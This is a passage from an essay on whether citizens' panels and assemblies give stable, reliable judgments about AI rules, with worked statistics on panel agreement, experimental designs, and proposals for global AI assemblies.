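Fairness alone doesn't require stability, since a coin toss is fair. It doesn't guarantee a good rule either, and *Position* points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. Most organisers want to claim that deliberation also leads to better judgments, and that claim does require stability. Suppose that there is a right answer to a yes-or-no question, and that each panel's majority finds it with probability $q$. If panels err independently, the chance $a$ that two of them agree is

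$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

taking $q$ to be at least one half. If two panels agree only 60% of the time, each is right about 72% of the time. If they share some source of error, such as a misleading briefing, the true figure is lower, because part of their agreement comes from making the same mistakes. A low rate of agreement therefore limits how reliable panels can be, while a high rate proves little.

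Steingrüber and Baum also doubt the best-known argument for trusting majorities, Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, the majority of a large group will almost certainly choose correctly if each voter judges independently and is right more often than not. Real voters rarely meet these conditions, and experts could vote instead of the public. The theorem also applies only if there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made a democratic procedure attractive.

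### Principles and cases

Nelson argues that people with conflicting interests can agree on AI ethics only "on the tamest of terms". Everyone supports fairness, for example, but people disagree vehemently about affirmative action. Steingrüber and Baum similarly worry that the values everyone can accept will be the "lowest common normative denominator", too thin to regulate an AI system. If developers add detail to make these values useful, they again impose rules that some people reject.

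A panel could decide a case directly, such as whether the chatbot should give its opinion on abortion, but with support near 60%, another panel might decide differently.

When a principle doesn't settle a case, somebody still has to decide it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the annotators who judge a model's responses to judges in court, because they have to interpret abstract principles and choose between conflicting ones. It warns that the process could become a "kangaroo court" if nobody examines those choices. Even if a principle is stable, annotators may therefore apply it inconsistently, at a stage the public can't see.

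Legal systems have the same problem and manage it by publishing rulings, which later courts can follow or overturn. A company could similarly have its panels vote on a principle and on a dozen cases under it. If the panels disagreed about a case, the company would at least know that the principle didn't settle it.

The trade-off is also less strict than it first appears. The easy kidney pairs were very specific, yet people's answers to them hardly varied. Specific rulings can be stable if one side clearly has the stronger argument, and many general principles are stable only because hardly anyone would defend the opposite. A panel choosing between two appealing principles, such as honesty and kindness, might well produce a close vote.

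### How to test stability directly

To find out what its 62% depends on, the company could run 16 panels of 200 people at the same time, all drawn at random from the same population. Four teams with different views would each write a version of the question and briefing. Two teams of human facilitators and two AI models would run the discussions. Each panel would get a different pairing of one of the four versions with one of the four facilitators.

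Support in any one panel is then roughly

$$Y = \mu + P + F + W + T$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the ways the company might have run the exercise, and the other terms are the effects of the panel, the facilitator, the wording and other framing, and the time. Because each briefing has been through all four kinds of facilitation, facilitators can't explain a difference between briefings. If panels vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two briefings has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2/4} \approx 2.8$ points, so the company could detect a gap of about 5.5.

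A particular facilitator might work unusually well or badly with a particular briefing. With only one panel for each combination, the company couldn't tell this effect apart from chance. Running two panels for each would solve the problem, but it would double the cost.

Six months later, the company would survey the same people again to measure reversion. It would also recruit several new panels, since only new panels can show whether a later exercise would give the same result. Finally, it would have different analysts and models turn each panel's output into rules. The models should receive the comments in several orders, because Zhu and colleagues found sensitivity to order.

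The first stage would need 3,200 people, about half as many as deliberated in Meta's 2022 forum. No published study appears to have run such a test on AI values, though the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes experiments on which kinds of deliberation best lead to robust agreement about AI governance.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) compared the principles people chose for an AI system when they knew their own position with those others chose without knowing it. The philosopher John Rawls called this lack of knowledge a "veil of ignorance", and it is meant to stop people from favouring themselves. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people behind the veil more often chose to prioritise the worst-off than those who knew their position, and more often endorsed that choice on reflection.

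How organisers set up the choice can change which AI principle people pick. Weidinger and colleagues see this as an argument for the veil, because considerations of fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk did. Their studies also show why it isn't always a defect when procedures give different results, since one procedure may be better. But they tested the veil, not group deliberation. Nautilus' article on the research, *Who should make the rules that govern AI?*, leaves open how to gather people's views repeatedly as opinions of AI change.

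Existing assemblies could include a small version of the test. In 2024, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random numbers about fraudulent online adverts that used deepfakes. According to Tang, then the digital minister, 447 people deliberated at tables of ten with AI facilitation, and an idea went forward only if its supporter convinced the rest of the table. The organisers could have given half the tables a different briefing at almost no cost. But if the correlation between people at the same table were 0.05, they could have detected only differences of about 11 points or more.

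### An invented example

Suppose that average support for a rule, over all the reasonable ways of running the exercise, is 60%, and that the company adopts any rule with more than 50%. Results vary with a standard deviation of 4 points for the panel, 3 for the facilitator, 6 for the framing and 5 for the time. These figures are invented, though 4 points is about what chance alone would produce with 200 people in groups of ten. If the four effects are independent and follow a bell curve, the total standard deviation for one run is

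$$\sqrt{4^2+3^2+6^2+5^2} = \sqrt{86} \approx 9.3$$

The average is 10 points above the threshold, or 1.08 standard deviations, so a single run rejects the rule about 14% of the time.

Averaging four runs divides the variance by four, but only for the things that change between runs.

| Design | Standard deviation | Chance of rejecting the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 9.3 | 14% |
| Four runs, everything varies | 4.6 | 1.5% |
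| Four runs at the same time | 6.3 | 6% |
| Four runs with the same framing | 7.0 | 7.5% |
| Four runs at the same time with the same framing | 8.2 | 11% |

A company would probably choose the last design, because it is the easiest to organise. That design uses four times as many people as a single run but lowers the risk only from 14% to 11%. Even a thousand runs with one framing would leave a risk of nearly 5% if the other conditions varied, because the 6 points for framing would never average out.

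Repeating the deliberation helps much less when the question is close. If average support were 53%, a single run would reject the rule 37% of the time, and the average of four fully varied runs would still reject it 26% of the time.

The calculation also treats every framing as equally good. If one of the four briefings is propaganda, including it makes the average worse. The company should vary the framing only among versions that informed people on both sides would accept as fair, and it would need someone outside the company to judge which versions qualify.

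### Repeating the process and keeping what survives

Fulay and colleagues note that in-person assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so few companies will hold four assemblies for every rule. Online exercises are much cheaper. A company with a fixed budget would usually learn more from four small online panels with different briefings than from one large panel with a single briefing.

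The company could keep only the rules that several panels support, instead of averaging the runs. In the invented example, each fully varied run approves the rule 86% of the time, so all four approve it only 55% of the time. If the company accepts three out of four, the rule passes 90% of the time. A rule with average support of 40% would pass a single run 14% of the time but three out of four runs only 1% of the time. Requiring three out of four therefore protects well against unpopular rules without losing many popular ones.

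Like the consensus score in Anthropic's experiment, a strict filter has the drawback of leaving mostly uncontroversial rules. If the panels can't agree on whether the chatbot should decline, the company falls back on its existing default, which no panel chose.

*Living constitutions* suggests recording disagreements by marking each provision as settled, contested, or deliberately left open for later interpretation. A contested provision would include a minority version with the same standing as the main text, and a deliberative body would review it on a schedule. If one group's position kept ending up as the minority version, readers could see that and ask whether others had captured the process.

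A disagreement counts as contested only if it persists after informed deliberation, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to an identifiable group. The last condition would exclude much of the instability in the earlier cases. If support for a rule falls from 60% to 48% because the briefing opens with a different argument, no identifiable group holds the minority view. A constitution would need another label for provisions whose support depends on how organisers present the question.

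The proposal's main test was a simulation of attacks on the process. A thousand simulated citizens proposed rules, and a committee of 50 voted on them. Developers, whom the simulation assumed to be honest, held half the seats. The process withstood these attacks until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful rules. But when at least 75% of citizens were doing so and developers held only a quarter of the seats, typically almost every rule that passed was harmful. Much of the protection therefore came from assuming that the developers were honest.

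The simulation is also weak evidence about whether two honest committees would agree. Each honest member voted independently on whether a proposal was harmful and was right 85% of the time, so a majority of 50 honest members would almost never be wrong. Real members hear the same briefing, which could mislead them all at once, and the simulation included no shared source of error like this. The researchers leave a trial with real people and repeated training to future work.

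### Training on the spread of opinion

A company could train its model on the whole split instead of picking a winner, as it could with rankings. In the invented example, support would fall between 51% and 69% in about two-thirds of single runs, so the model's behaviour would usually shift only moderately.

It's less clear what a model should do with a 60–40 split. It could decline six times out of ten and give an opinion the other four. Creel and Hellman favour some randomness in hiring software, so that the same person doesn't get the same wrong answer everywhere. In a chatbot, randomness would mean that two users with the same question get different treatment for no reason. It would also be useless as a safeguard against dangerous requests, since a user with a 40% chance of getting help on each attempt has a 92% chance of getting it at least once in five attempts.

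A better use of the split is to tell users about it. *Living constitutions* lists this among the options for contested provisions, along with using the main version as a default and referring the question to a human. On abortion, the chatbot could describe the main positions and the reasons people give for them. This works when users want to understand a disagreement, but it can't settle whether the chatbot should ever express a view of its own, because describing the positions is one of the answers the panel was asked to choose between.

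### Letting users choose within limits

If the company lets each user decide whether to hear the chatbot's opinion, it matters much less whether 62% or 48% of a panel wanted the chatbot to decline. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that disagreement about an AI system's behaviour causes few problems when that behaviour hardly affects anyone besides the user, and becomes more dangerous only when the system substantially harms other people. Steingrüber and Baum would also let users choose among several AIs with different values, so that no single set of rules becomes unavoidable.

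Letting each user choose is probably the best remedy for matters such as tone, humour or how much the chatbot remembers. It works less well for abortion, because a participant might object to the chatbot's opinion because of its influence on millions of other voters. Letting each user switch the opinion on doesn't answer that objection.

User choice also leaves a smaller version of the same problem, because somebody has to set the limits and the default, and many users will never change the default. But a company could focus its panels on those decisions. It would then have fewer questions to repeat, and it could reserve the full test for limits that affect people other than the user.

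### Standing and global assemblies

Most current proposals for public deliberation on AI are more ambitious than a company panel. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) was an early case for governing AI with people chosen by lottery. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, recalled in an article for Democracy Without Borders that she and John Tasioulas had proposed replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a global citizens' assembly, or adding such an assembly to the board.

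In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore (2026) now proposes three stages, because a global assembly might come too late. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, and language models would draft a global constitution for AI within months. People would then test and revise the draft in online discussions with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, and a final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text. The result would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

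The huge number of participants would help less than one might expect. In the invented example, an infinitely large panel would remove only the 4 points of panel variation, so the risk of rejecting the rule would fall from 14% to 12%. Landemore accepts that chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the values of leading models are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries, and suggests having several models draft together.

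The later stages could check the first, since they would involve different people and methods and take place in a different year. But if every assembly begins with the chatbots' draft, agreement with it may only show that people tend to keep a text that already exists. To avoid this problem, some of the national assemblies would have to write their own principles before seeing the draft.

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global deliberation made part of international AI governance. In September 2026 it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed a similar option, a network of local dialogues with a common framework. Running many assemblies with one toolkit would show how much results vary between places, but any slant in the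 toolkit would affect them all. Randomly assigning each community one of two versions of the key questions would reveal part of that slant for very little money.

The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries, each on its own subject, such as safety or economic change, with a further jury to resolve conflicts between them. No two juries would answer the same question. Giving each subject to two juries would double the cost but show how often their conclusions depend on who happened to serve.

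Global assemblies also raise a problem of inequality. Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that participatory methods depend on social infrastructure, so communities with less of it may have less influence over AI.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global assembly for a different purpose, to help rival labs and governments slow down together. They argue that each would accept a slower pace if it could trust the others to do the same, which requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. An assembly independent of the companies and of any national government might be such a witness. Instability would be especially damaging here, because a government that disliked the assembly's finding could convene another assembly and hope for the opposite result.

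Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would limit assemblies to saying what society values and how much risk it accepts, and later reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, and officials would handle emergencies within bounds an assembly set in advance. If a newly drawn assembly carried out the review, it could also vote again on the original questions before learning how the first assembly answered them.
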